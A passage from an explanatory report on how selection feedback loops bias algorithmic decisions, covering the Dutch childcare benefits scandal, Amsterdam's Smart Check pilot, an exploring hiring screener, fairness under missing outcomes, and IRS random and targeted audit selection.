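The checks also had to be accurate, which is doubtful. Officials could choose whether to ask for a few documents or for complete evidence over a longer period. If each document has a 5% chance of being missing, an applicant who must supply two will fail about 10% of the time, and one who must supply twelve will fail 46% of the time. Applicants who were checked more closely would look more error-prone even if they were equally careful. The model would then learn how closely officials had checked, much as a policing model can learn where officers search most. The records show that the officials' conclusions went into the training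 data, but not that officials demanded more from non-Dutch applicants, so this part of the loop remains an inference.

Dropping nationality as an indicator did not remove the disparity either. In one month of 2019, after it had been dropped, 21.2% of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applicants lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* found almost the same gap between 2015 and 2019, when 21% of the people officials checked lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. One likely reason is another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the authority used to tell how long someone had been in the country. The median age of the number was two years among those selected and 28 years among all recipients. The ministry explained that a new indicator could make an older one redundant, so nationality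 may have lost its predictive value partly because other indicators carried the same information.

On this evidence, Amnesty was right that the model learned from its own selections and kept flagging non-Dutch applicants more often. There is no good evidence that retraining increased the bias, and the falling weight of nationality is evidence against the simplest version of that claim. The ministry attributes some of the pattern to people on low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but concedes that it cannot rule out bias in how the model worked.

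### The model's share of the harm

The model was also only one of the ways people came under suspicion. Separate teams investigated childcare providers and then the parents who used them. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials looked into all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. This discrimination took only a database search, without machine learning. The Ministerie van Financiën at first told parliament that the investigations of childcare providers had not used the model. It corrected this in April 2022 in another *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), explaining that a screening team had added risk scores to its files and could pass them on to the investigators.

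Dividing the damage between the model and the rules by percentage makes little sense, because each multiplied the other's effects. The model made some people much more likely to be checked, and the rules made a check ruinous. Under proportionate rules, the mother in the example would have waited for her increase and repaid perhaps €200. Without the model, the authority would still have ruined families under the same rules, but it would have selected them for checks in other ways.

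As part of its defence, the government told Amnesty that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had not found that officials stopped anyone's benefits because of nationality, and that the model did not process data on race or ethnicity. Amnesty replied that selecting people for inspection partly by nationality was already discrimination, whatever the official did next. Amnesty's argument is stronger, especially because the inspection itself delayed payments. By April 2022, the ministry had accepted that the tax authority should not have used the model in this form.

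The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) cites official statistics showing that almost half of the recognised victims were born abroad. It found enough evidence to presume that the authority's hard line on fraud was indirectly discriminatory, so the authority had to prove otherwise in each individual complaint.

In December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money, while others faced years of waiting. Amnesty objected that the scheme offered no redress for the discrimination itself. In April 2022, the ministry was still considering whether to compensate people for having been selected by the model. Amnesty also wants governments to ban self-learning algorithms from decisions that affect people's rights, which goes well beyond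 the EU's legal duties for systems that keep learning.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Dutch cities have built similar models to find errors and fraud in welfare claims. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports examined the inner workings of Rotterdam's model and published their findings in 2023. The city told them it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, a step the tax authority had also left out.

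Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that Lighthouse Reports describes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city wanted to send fewer applicants to investigators while finding more real problems. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, not including nationality, ethnicity or gender, and staff could see how each piece affected the score. But the city trained it on past investigations, so it could reproduce the judgements of earlier caseworkers.

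The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for that version, with conflicting results.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
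| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but a smaller share of their flags were wrong. The figures imply that caseworkers judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones to merit investigation. Because these rates differ, no adjustment can equalise all the measures at once. If the caseworkers' judgements were biased, every row except the first is also unreliable. The city chose to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

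To do this, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. Before the change, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at nearly the same rate, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened.

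From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the promising early results had vindicated the approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. But the model's biases had reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports could not establish why. Because the pilot was short, chance may have affected the results for each group. The journalists also depended on the city to run their tests, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

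The pilot also failed to make investigations more efficient. It led to more of them, but each was hardly more or less likely to find a problem than under the old process. This was partly because of how the model was calibrated. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not obviously have removed the new bias. Members of the city council and the panel that represented welfare recipients were also worried about bias and the use of personal data. In late November 2023, Amsterdam announced that it was shelving Smart Check.

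## Résumé screening that explores: giving uncertain candidates a chance

Like a bank, an employer learns least about the applicants it distrusts. If most past interviews went to applicants from a few backgrounds, software trained on those interviews will have little basis for judging anyone else. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested a screening algorithm that treats this uncertainty as a reason to interview someone.

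The study used a Fortune 500 company's records of 88,666 applications for jobs in business analysis, finance and data science, submitted from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and only one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

In this study, an applicant's "quality" is the chance that the company would hire them if it interviewed them. This is a practical measure, since interviews take skilled staff away from other work. But using it means accepting the interviewers' judgement as correct, so if they were biased, a screener that predicts their decisions well will be biased too.

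### Three screeners and a bonus for uncertainty

All three screeners start from the same kind of statistical model, which uses 106 facts about an applicant's education, work history, demographics and chosen job to estimate the probability of being hired. The model is modestly accurate. It ranks an interviewed applicant whom the company hired above one whom it did not hire 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues trained it on the 2,617 applicants from 2016 and 2017 whom the company interviewed. Each screener then chose from the 39,947 people who applied later, picking as many as the recruiters had actually interviewed.

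The simplest screener trains once and never changes. It appears only in an earlier draft, Li, Raymond and Bergman's *Hiring as Exploration* (2021). Another retrains after every 100 applicants, adding the outcomes of people it chose. The exploring screener retrains in the same way, but it ranks applicants by

score = p̂ + 1.96 × B,

where p̂ is the predicted probability of being hired and B measures how uncertain that prediction is. The multiplier 1.96 is the usual one for a 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the most optimistic value that the data still allow. With a multiplier of zero, the exploring screener would behave exactly like the retraining one.

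The full formula for the uncertainty is B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀV⁻¹(x − x̄)], where x lists the applicant's characteristics, x̄ is their average, and V measures how much each characteristic has varied among past cases. An applicant gets a large bonus for differing from the average in ways that are rare in the data. If the only characteristic is which of two groups the applicant belongs to, the formula simplifies to B = √[(1 − s)/m], where m is the number of past cases from the applicant's group and s is that group's share of all cases.

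Suppose the data contain 900 people from a well-known group and 100 from a little-known one. A candidate from the well-known group has a predicted chance of 20%, and a candidate from the little-known group has a predicted chance of 10%. The first candidate's uncertainty is √(0.1/900) = 0.011, which gives a score of 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. The second candidate's uncertainty is √(0.9/100) = 0.095, which gives a score of 0.10 + 0.19 = 0.29. The retraining screener would interview the first candidate, and the exploring screener would interview the second.

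The bonus shrinks as evidence comes in. After 300 more interviews with the little-known group, its bonus is down to 0.08. If its predicted chance is still 10%, its candidates now score 0.18 and rank below the well-known group's, who score 0.24. If the interviews have raised the prediction to 18%, its candidates score 0.26 and keep getting interviews.

The real screener computes the bonus from all the characteristics together, so both race and an unusual degree count. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average. But when about one applicant in twenty gets an interview, a small difference near the cut-off can change who is chosen.

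### Judging people nobody interviewed

The company recorded applicants' race and ethnicity whether or not it interviewed them, so Li and colleagues could count how many people from each group each screener picked. The quality of those picks was harder to measure because the company never interviewed most of them, so they assessed it in three ways.

The researchers began with the 2,275 later applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. They built another model to imitate the recruiters' preferences, had each model pick its top half, and compared the applicants picked by only one of them. The company had hired 16.6% of those picked only by the exploring screener and 6.3% of those picked only by the recruiter model. This comparison may be unfair to the recruiters, who could have done their most useful work before the interviews by weeding out hopeless applicants.

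The next estimate covers all applicants, interviewed or not. It gives more weight to an interviewed applicant if recruiters seldom interviewed people with that kind of résumé. The same kind of weighting can correct police records for where officers went. The method works only if interviewed applicants resemble those who had the same recorded résumé but were not interviewed. That is plausible here because recruiters saw little that is missing from the data, although they knew which university an applicant had attended and the model had only broader categories, such as the university's rank.

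Li and colleagues tested that assumption using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot weaknesses that were missing from the data, the applicants picked by strict recruiters should have done better at interview than those picked by lenient ones, but they did not.

The lottery can also be used to identify borderline applicants, who get an interview only if they are assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these applicants, the company hired about 8.5% of those the exploring screener scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. Li and colleagues treat this as support for the screener, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be chance, so the evidence for the screener's accuracy comes mainly from the other two methods.

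### What the screeners chose

The table gives the published figures, with hire rates from the weighting method.

| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share, 2021 draft | Hire rate, 2021 draft | Black and Hispanic share, 2025 | Hire rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Screener trained once | 2% | 24% | not included | not included |
| Screener that retrains | 5% | 35% | 4.2% | 32% |
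| Screener with the bonus | 24% | 33% | 24.3% | 27% |

Compared with the recruiters, all the screeners found people whom the company was much more likely to hire, but those without the bonus interviewed far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Retraining did not widen this gap. In the 2021 draft, it slightly corrected the original model's bias instead of entrenching it, raising the Black and Hispanic share from 2% to 5%, which was still half the recruiters' level.

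Based on the 2025 figures, making 100 hires would take about 313 interviews if the retraining screener selected the candidates, 370 if the exploring screener did and 1,000 if the recruiters did. Exploration adds about 57 interviews per 100 hires, which is small compared with the reduction from using either model. The difference may be temporary, since the two screeners' estimated hire rates were almost identical by the end of the period.

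The extra interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants mostly displaced Asian applicants, who were 58% of the pool and 57% of the recruiters' choices but only 43% of the exploring screener's. The data already included many Asian applicants, so being Asian added little to an applicant's exploration bonus. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring screener, the Asian share rose to 63%, and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' level. Estimated quality fell only slightly. An employer worried that using race might be illegal could therefore leave it out and keep part of the gain.

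Li and colleagues also gave a retraining screener a quota that matched its choices to the make-up of the applicant pool. Its estimated hire rate dropped to about 10%. They blame the quota's rigid timing, which forced the screener to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100, however strong or weak that batch was. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the other 87% of interviews had still gone to people with a hire rate near 32%, the overall rate would have stayed around 28% even if the company had hired none of the remaining 13%. The result is weak evidence against quotas, and it may also reflect noise in the weighted estimates.

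### How far the result carries

The screeners ran only on the company's old records, so they could learn only from people whom they chose and the recruiters had also interviewed. Li and colleagues give the example of a screener that selects 50 theatre graduates when recruiters interviewed only five. It learns from those five, stays uncertain, and selects more theatre graduates in the next round than it would have in real use. The 24% share may be too high for the same reason. It showed no sign of falling over the 16 months. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the Black and Hispanic candidates did well enough to keep their places, but slow learning would also keep the bonuses, and therefore the share, high.

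There is also little evidence about how well the chosen people would do the job. The company had performance ratings for only 180 of the hires in the analysis, and promotion records for 233. In these small samples, hires the recruiters preferred tended to have worse ratings, while hires the exploring screener scored higher tended to be promoted more.

All of this evidence comes from one company with many highly educated applicants. An employer that explores may also do well partly because its competitors overlook the same people. If every employer explored, they would compete for those candidates, and each would gain less. Li and colleagues found no report of a firm using such a screener, so its effects on a real workforce are unknown.

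### When a greedy screener corrects itself

A greedy screener always takes the applicants with the highest predictions. It can do as well as an exploring screener, or better, if it starts with plenty of data and the quality of applicants is not changing, because it then has little left to learn. It can also recover from underestimating a group as long as it still selects some of that group's members, as it does in Komiyama and Noda's hiring model when each opening has one candidate from each group.

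Without exploration, however, recovery may be slow. In a simulation, Li and colleagues made the quality of Black applicants rise steadily through 2018 until the company would have hired them all. They assigned every applicant an outcome, so the screeners could learn from everyone they picked. The exploring screener at first picked more Black applicants because its predictions for them were uncertain. Their success then raised those predictions, and by the end it picked Black applicants almost exclusively. The retraining screener also detected the change, but much later, because it had selected so few Black applicants for interviews.

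Exploration helped most with groups that the retraining screener rarely chose. But when the simulated quality of a minority group fell, the exploring screener interviewed far fewer of its members. A bonus for uncertainty therefore gives people a chance to prove themselves without permanently favoring those who turn out to be weaker.

### Who bears the cost of a trial

A trial interview takes some staff time and perhaps a day of the candidate's time. Most trial candidates will not get the job, but that is also true of the people recruiters choose. The clearest loser is the applicant with a better prediction who would otherwise have been interviewed and never finds out why they weren't.

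Trials in other fields can hurt the people they are meant to help. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* simulates lending in which a refusal leaves an applicant's credit score unchanged, while a default lowers it by one point out of ten. A trial loan to someone unlikely to repay can therefore leave that person worse off than a rejection.

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, identify three settings in which exploration is hard to defend: decisions with serious consequences, decisions that must treat similar people alike, and processes with too few decisions to benefit from what is learned. They cite an experiment in which exploring policies overtook a fixed rule only at the fiftieth step. People who came earlier were worse off because of exploration that benefited those who came later.

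Lee and colleagues also warn that random exploration can give two people with the same record different answers, which might breach European anti-discrimination law. The uncertainty bonus avoids part of this problem because it isn't random, so identical applicants in the same round get the same score. But an identical applicant a few months later may get a lower score, because the bonus shrinks as the screener learns from earlier candidates.

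Exploration is therefore easiest to justify when the trial itself gives the candidate an opportunity, failure does little damage, and similar candidates could benefit. Job interviews meet these conditions better than loans do.

### Uncertainty that falls unevenly

Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to lending. Their argument is that applicants from a group that banks used to exclude should not suffer because the bank knows little about them. In the simplest version, the bank lends if

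p̂ + Δ > threshold,

where p̂ is the predicted probability of repayment and Δ is half the width of its 95% confidence interval. Suppose the threshold is 70% and two applicants each have a predicted probability of 65%. If the margin is two percentage points for the first and ten for the second, the bank refuses the first at 67% and lends to the second at 75%.

They tested several forms of exploration on simulated loan applications over ten quarters, with full information about the first quarter only. One form picks applicants at random from those whose confidence intervals include the threshold, until an exploration budget runs out, and leaves clear acceptances and rejections unchanged. In the simulations, even such simple methods could improve measures of fairness without lowering the lender's returns. When the data contained no bias, all the methods performed about equally well, so exploring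 did no harm.

Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action because the preference depends on uncertainty, not group membership. That is correct, but the two can overlap. In the hiring study, the screener used race to calculate uncertainty, and hiding race from it cut the Black and Hispanic share by ten percentage points. The rule also uses only the favourable end of the interval. An applicant with a wide interval could just as easily be a worse risk than predicted, and would then have to deal with a default.

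### Measuring fairness when outcomes are missing

A lender or employer that explores still needs to check whether it treats groups fairly. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires qualified people in every group to have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a lender accepts 90% of the qualified applicants in one group and 50% in another, a gap of 40 percentage points. The lender can recognise qualified applicants only among those it accepted, and its acceptance rate among those is 100% in both groups, so the gap it measures is always zero, however unfair its decisions are.

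*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves this and proposes a way round it, which is to use a second model to predict the missing outcomes. This introduces errors of its own. If the aim is for both groups to have the same share of qualified people, then

measured gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀,

where r is the proportion of each group that the lender rejects and ε is the amount by which the model overestimates the qualified share of those rejected. Suppose the groups are equally qualified. The lender rejects 20% of group 1 and predicts their outcomes accurately, but it rejects 70% of group 0 and underestimates their qualified share by 20 percentage points. The measured gap is then 0 − 0.7 × (−0.2) = 0.14, which makes group 0 look 14 points less qualified than it is.

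A lender can reduce this error by predicting better or by rejecting fewer people from the group it predicts badly. The paper's algorithm, SELLF, does both. It learns by trial and error in a simulated population whose characteristics change in response to its decisions. Its training penalises measured unfairness. It also penalises rejecting people who are very unlike anyone accepted so far, because predictions about them are the hardest to check.

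In the lending simulation, SELLF kept the average gap in equality of opportunity to 0.03. Four methods that ignored fairness or measured it only among accepted applicants had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, while a comparison method with access to every outcome had a gap of 0.05. Fairness cost about 60% of the profit, however. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money, and SELLF averaged 1,246, compared with 1,625 for a lender interested only in profit. In a simulation of admissions to an exam preparation programme, no method met the target gap of 0.05. SELLF and the method with access to every outcome both had gaps of 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the method that ignored fairness.

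SELLF trained for 500,000 simulated steps, far more trial and error than most employers or lenders could carry out on real people. The paper suggests adapting the method to historical data, since learning from live decisions may be infeasible when the stakes are high. A more practical variant rejected anyone whose chance of acceptance would have been below 25%, and it still held the lending gap to 0.05. A lender may therefore not need to take chances on its weakest applicants.

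### When people stop investing in qualifications

The screeners discussed so far misjudge people, and more evidence would correct them. A system can also cause the low qualifications it predicts. Lydia Liu, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, describes joint work on this in Microsoft Research's *When bias begets bias*. In the model, each person spends money or time on becoming qualified if the expected reward for someone in their group exceeds the cost. The institution then adjusts its selection rule to suit the people it sees, people respond to the new rule, and the cycle continues.

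Suppose a job is worth $20,000 to an applicant and training for it costs $3,000. If training raises the chance of getting the job from 5% to 30%, the training is worth $5,000, so people will pay for it. If a screener undervalues a group so badly that training raises its members' chances only from 5% to 10%, the training is worth $1,000 to them, so they won't pay for it. Fewer people in that group will then be qualified, and the next set of data will accurately reflect this.

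Liu's example is a university that selects students by their score on the SAT, an American entrance exam. Qualified students from one group score above 1200, while those from another score above 1500. The university sets the cutoff at 1400, which gives the first group less reason to become qualified. The next year, fewer qualified people score between 1200 and 1500, so the university raises the cutoff to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

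Liu and colleagues trace such loops to two common conditions. First, no single rule works best for every group, which tends to produce several stable outcomes, each favouring a different group. Second, nobody can judge qualifications perfectly from the available information, so the institution's rule depends on how many people in each group are already qualified.

Random checks would not break this loop, because they would confirm that the group is now less qualified. An uncertainty bonus might help indirectly by making training worthwhile again, but it would shrink as evidence accumulated. Liu and colleagues considered two other remedies. When qualifications are hard to judge, using a separate rule for each group may keep a group's qualification rate low where a shared rule would have raised it over time. Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified, for instance through tuition at a good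 school, raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in the long run, whether qualifications were easy or hard to judge. Earlier research had found that subsidies could harm disadvantaged groups, but those subsidies paid for help such as exam coaching, which raises students' scores without making them better qualified.

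## Tax audits: random checks as outside evidence

A tax authority, like the Dutch benefits office, learns most about the people it already suspects. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits roughly one individual return in 185, so it never finds out whether there were errors in most of the others. But it also audits a random sample of taxpayers, which gives it outside evidence about returns that its usual methods would not select.

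### How the IRS picks returns

The IRS keeps most of its audit selection methods secret so that taxpayers can't game them, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes them in outline. The agency selects returns for ordinary "operational" audits using simple rules, manual review and computer risk scores. It conducts about 70% of audits by post, and these usually cover a few items on the return. If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the disputed items.

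The IRS chose these returns for audit because they looked suspicious, so the results are a poor guide to everyone else's returns. An official who asks only for proof that a child lives with the taxpayer will miss business income hidden on the same return. Some of the recorded errors may only mean that the taxpayer didn't answer a letter.

The National Research Program (NRP), which drew its first sample from returns for 2001, largely avoids the first two problems. It groups returns by characteristics such as income and credits claimed, then picks some at random from each group. Examiners check those returns almost line by line. The IRS knows each return's chance of selection, so it can weight the results by the inverse of that chance, as in the policing example, to represent all taxpayers. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they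 pay on time. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the random audits also train a risk model called the Discriminant Function, which helps select returns for some operational audits. Because the model isn't trained on the results of operational audits, it doesn't learn from its own selections. It can still be wrong, but it won't rate a group as honest merely because nobody audited that group.

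Other models may not have this protection. In 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration recommended that the IRS use examination results to monitor and refine its AI selection models. The added data could well improve those models, and Henderson and colleagues found that adding non-random audits improved their own predictions. But using these results could also create the kind of loop that the Discriminant Function avoids, which would make an independent random sample more important.

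### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated each person's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They applied this method to about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014.

Because the probabilities are imperfect, the researchers calculated a range for the gap in audit rates. For one end, they divided each taxpayer between the groups, so someone with an 80% probability of being Black counted as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. For the other, they fitted a straight line to show how the audit rate rises with the probability, and took the difference between its values at 0 and 100%.

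Suppose half of taxpayers have an 80% probability of being Black and half have a 20% probability, and the IRS audits 2% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others. The two halves then have audit rates of 1.8% and 1.2%. Splitting each person between the two racial groups according to these probabilities gives audit rates of 1.68% and 1.32%. That gap of 0.36 points is too small because each group's figure includes people from the other. A line fitted to audit rates against probability rises by 0.6 points between 20% and 80%, so it rises by one point between 0% and 100%, which is the correct gap. But the line would overestimate the gap if people in mostly Black neighbourhoods also faced more audits whatever their own race. The true gap would then lie between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues matched some taxpayers to records of self-reported race and found evidence that the conditions needed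 for this held.

"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, or roughly 1.2% to 1.7% against 0.4%. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low to moderate incomes. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and claimants face more audits, which explains only part of the gap. Among claimants alone, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others, and the gap persisted between people who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

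### What the model was asked to find

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what would have happened under different selection rules. They could not learn this from operational audits, because a new rule would pick returns that the IRS had never examined. So they simulated the rules on returns from nearly 72,000 random NRP audits, where they already knew what an examiner had found in each return.

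The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants is designed to find overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays out even if they exceed the tax a person owes. In simulations, rules designed for that purpose selected Black claimants at higher rates than others, while rules designed to find the largest total of underreported tax selected them at lower rates.

This happens because the two goals direct audits at different errors. Suppose one claimant wrongly claims a child and receives $3,500 too much in credits, while another hides business income and underpays by $9,000, of which $2,000 comes from overclaimed credits. A rule that targets overclaimed credits would select the first claimant, while one that targets all underreported tax would select the second. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children, while the claimants who hid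 the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

This gap could have arisen without a feedback loop, and better data alone would not have removed it. Even a perfectly accurate model would have selected the wrong people if the aim was to recover the most tax. The prediction model also seemed to add to the disparity, since the gap was wider than differences in overclaiming could explain. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the available information about custody and parenthood may predict errors better for one group than the other, but secrecy about the real model limited what they could test.

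Changing the goal would cost money, because audits of business income are more expensive than letters asking about children, although they also uncover more unpaid tax. There is also legal pressure against the change, since under federal law agencies are expected to keep improper payments below 10%. On the government's payment-accuracy page *Internal Revenue Service - Earned Income Tax Credit*, the IRS estimates that meeting this standard for refundable credits would take 4.2 million more audits. If it moved staff from other work to do them, it would lose about $6.4 billion in enforcement revenue. The IRS argues there that pursuing the wider tax gap is a better use of its resources.

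After the study first appeared in January 2023, the IRS sharply reduced the number of EITC audits and changed how it selected them, according to Commissioner Daniel Werfel (Fortune, 2024). Fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall racial gap, because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often. But halving every claimant's audit rate would not change the ratio between Black and non-Black claimants' rates. Only the new selection criteria could change that ratio, and the announcement does not show whether they did.

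### One set of audits for two purposes

Random audits find less money than targeted ones, so Henderson and colleagues, including IRS researchers, looked for a way to combine the two. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, is designed to find as much underreported tax as possible while also producing an unbiased estimate of the total across all taxpayers, including those who aren't audited.

First, a model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. The system can take a few of the highest predictions automatically. It turns the other predictions into scores between 0 and 1, for instance with the formula

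score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r − κ))),

where r is the predicted amount and κ is the prediction for the last return that would make the cut if the system simply took the highest ones. That borderline return scores 0.5. The setting α controls how sharply the scores separate. Near zero, every return scores about 0.5 and selection is almost random, while a large α concentrates audits on the highest predictions.

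The system then groups returns with similar scores into bins. For each audit, it draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score and picks a return at random from that bin. Since every return has a known chance of selection, analysts can weight the results as in the NRP.

Suppose there are 1,000 returns in three bins and enough staff for 50 audits.

| Average score | Returns in the bin | Expected audits | Weight of each audit | Average tax found |
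|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 5 | 140 | $200 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 15 | 13.3 | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 30 | 3.3 | $4,000 |

The expected revenue is $136,000, compared with $37,000 from 50 purely random audits. The raw average of $2,720 per audit is far too high for the whole population, but applying the weights gives the correct figure of $740. Discarding surplus records, as in the policing repair, would also remove the bias, but it would waste data from audits that people had already undergone.

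The weakness is that a few audits can change the estimate a lot. If one of the five audits in the lowest bin had found $10,000 instead of $200, the estimate would rise from $740 to about $2,100. The method can limit this by guaranteeing each bin a minimum chance of selection, though this reduces revenue somewhat.

### What the greedy learner gained and lost

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on NRP audits from 2006 to 2014, treating them as the whole population. Each system could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year and received the results a year late. All the systems started with two years of random audits. The table shows averages over 20 runs. "Bias" is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and "spread" is the standard deviation between runs, both as a percentage of the true value.

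| System | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, always taking the highest predictions | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

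Adaptive Bin Sampling raised 5% to 7% less revenue than the greedy learner, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The greedy learner did not get stuck because changes in the returns from year to year and errors in its own predictions made it explore enough by accident, as can happen with greedy hiring tools. Henderson and colleagues warn that such accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population. They also tried an uncertainty bonus like the one in the hiring study. It led to more audits of high earners but no more revenue, probably because predictions about high earners are less precise anyway.

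The case for the unbiased method is weaker when spread is counted as well as bias. With both included, the greedy learner's estimate would typically be about 19% off, compared with 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling and 10% for the greedy learner with some random audits. That last system looks best for a single estimate. But averaging nine independent estimates would cut a 24.5% spread to about 8%, while a persistent bias would remain. In real use, nobody would know the size of that bias without an unbiased sample for comparison. Henderson and colleagues therefore consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes.

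### The limits of a random audit

Random checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation, about 319 of every 600 random audits found less than $200, compared with 219 of every 600 for the greedy learner. Research audits are also unusually thorough. At a 1995 congressional hearing on an earlier programme, critics objected that a few taxpayers bore most of the burden of research that benefited the whole system. The *2025 Purple Book* (2024) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, the IRS's internal watchdog for taxpayers, describes past proposals to compensate the audited taxpayers or to waive any tax, interest and penalties resulting from the audits. Compensation seems fair because the public benefits from the research. Waiving the tax is harder to justify because it would reward the people who had underpaid most.

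A random sample can also be too small to reveal much about a minority. The NRP used to include more than 2,500 EITC returns a year, but GAO found that the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500. If 30% of 500 claims contained errors, the margin of error for claimants as a whole would be about four percentage points. Black taxpayers make 21% of claims, so about 105 of the 500 claimants would be Black, and the margin for them would be about nine points. Elzayn and colleagues pooled nearly 72,000 random audits, which would take 48 years to collect again at 1,500 a year.

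Even thorough examiners miss things, so the IRS raises its estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year to account for this. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally found different problems than the NRP's usual examiners did. Choosing returns at random doesn't make examiners equally good at finding every kind of evasion.

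Random audits also help only if the agency uses the results. GAO reported in 2024 that the IRS had not followed an earlier GAO recommendation to link NRP data to its enforcement work. The IRS's plan for spending its new funding did not address sole proprietors, one of the largest sources of unpaid tax, even though its random audits had measured the problem.

### A smaller sample and fewer auditors

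The IRS's National Research Program has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2018. The IRS then redesigned it. For 2021, a model helped sort returns into groups, from which the agency drew 1,500 at random, giving every return some chance of selection. The agency chose another 2,500 because they seemed likely to produce a large tax change. Only the first sample is a random check on the whole population. Officials are exploring ways to add operational audits to the estimates, but those audits aren't chosen at random, so they bring back the problem of selection bias.

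According to GAO, the programme was still active in August 2025, when officials finalised a memo on its annual sampling. In 2024, before the agency's large staff cuts, officials told GAO that they expected to keep the total at 4,000 returns a year, so the actual size of the 2025 and 2026 samples is uncertain. CFO Brew, citing TIGTA, reported that the IRS had lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff by January 2026, and that new audits of individual returns fell by 30% in fiscal year 2025. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials warn that fewer audits may leave too little data to retrain the selection models when tax law changes. The research division had also lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

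The published estimates are out of date. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the projections for 2022 still relied on random audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, adjusted for newer filing patterns. The IRS has delayed the update planned for autumn 2025, and its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are.

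## Language models in a hiring game: new stereotypes from chance results

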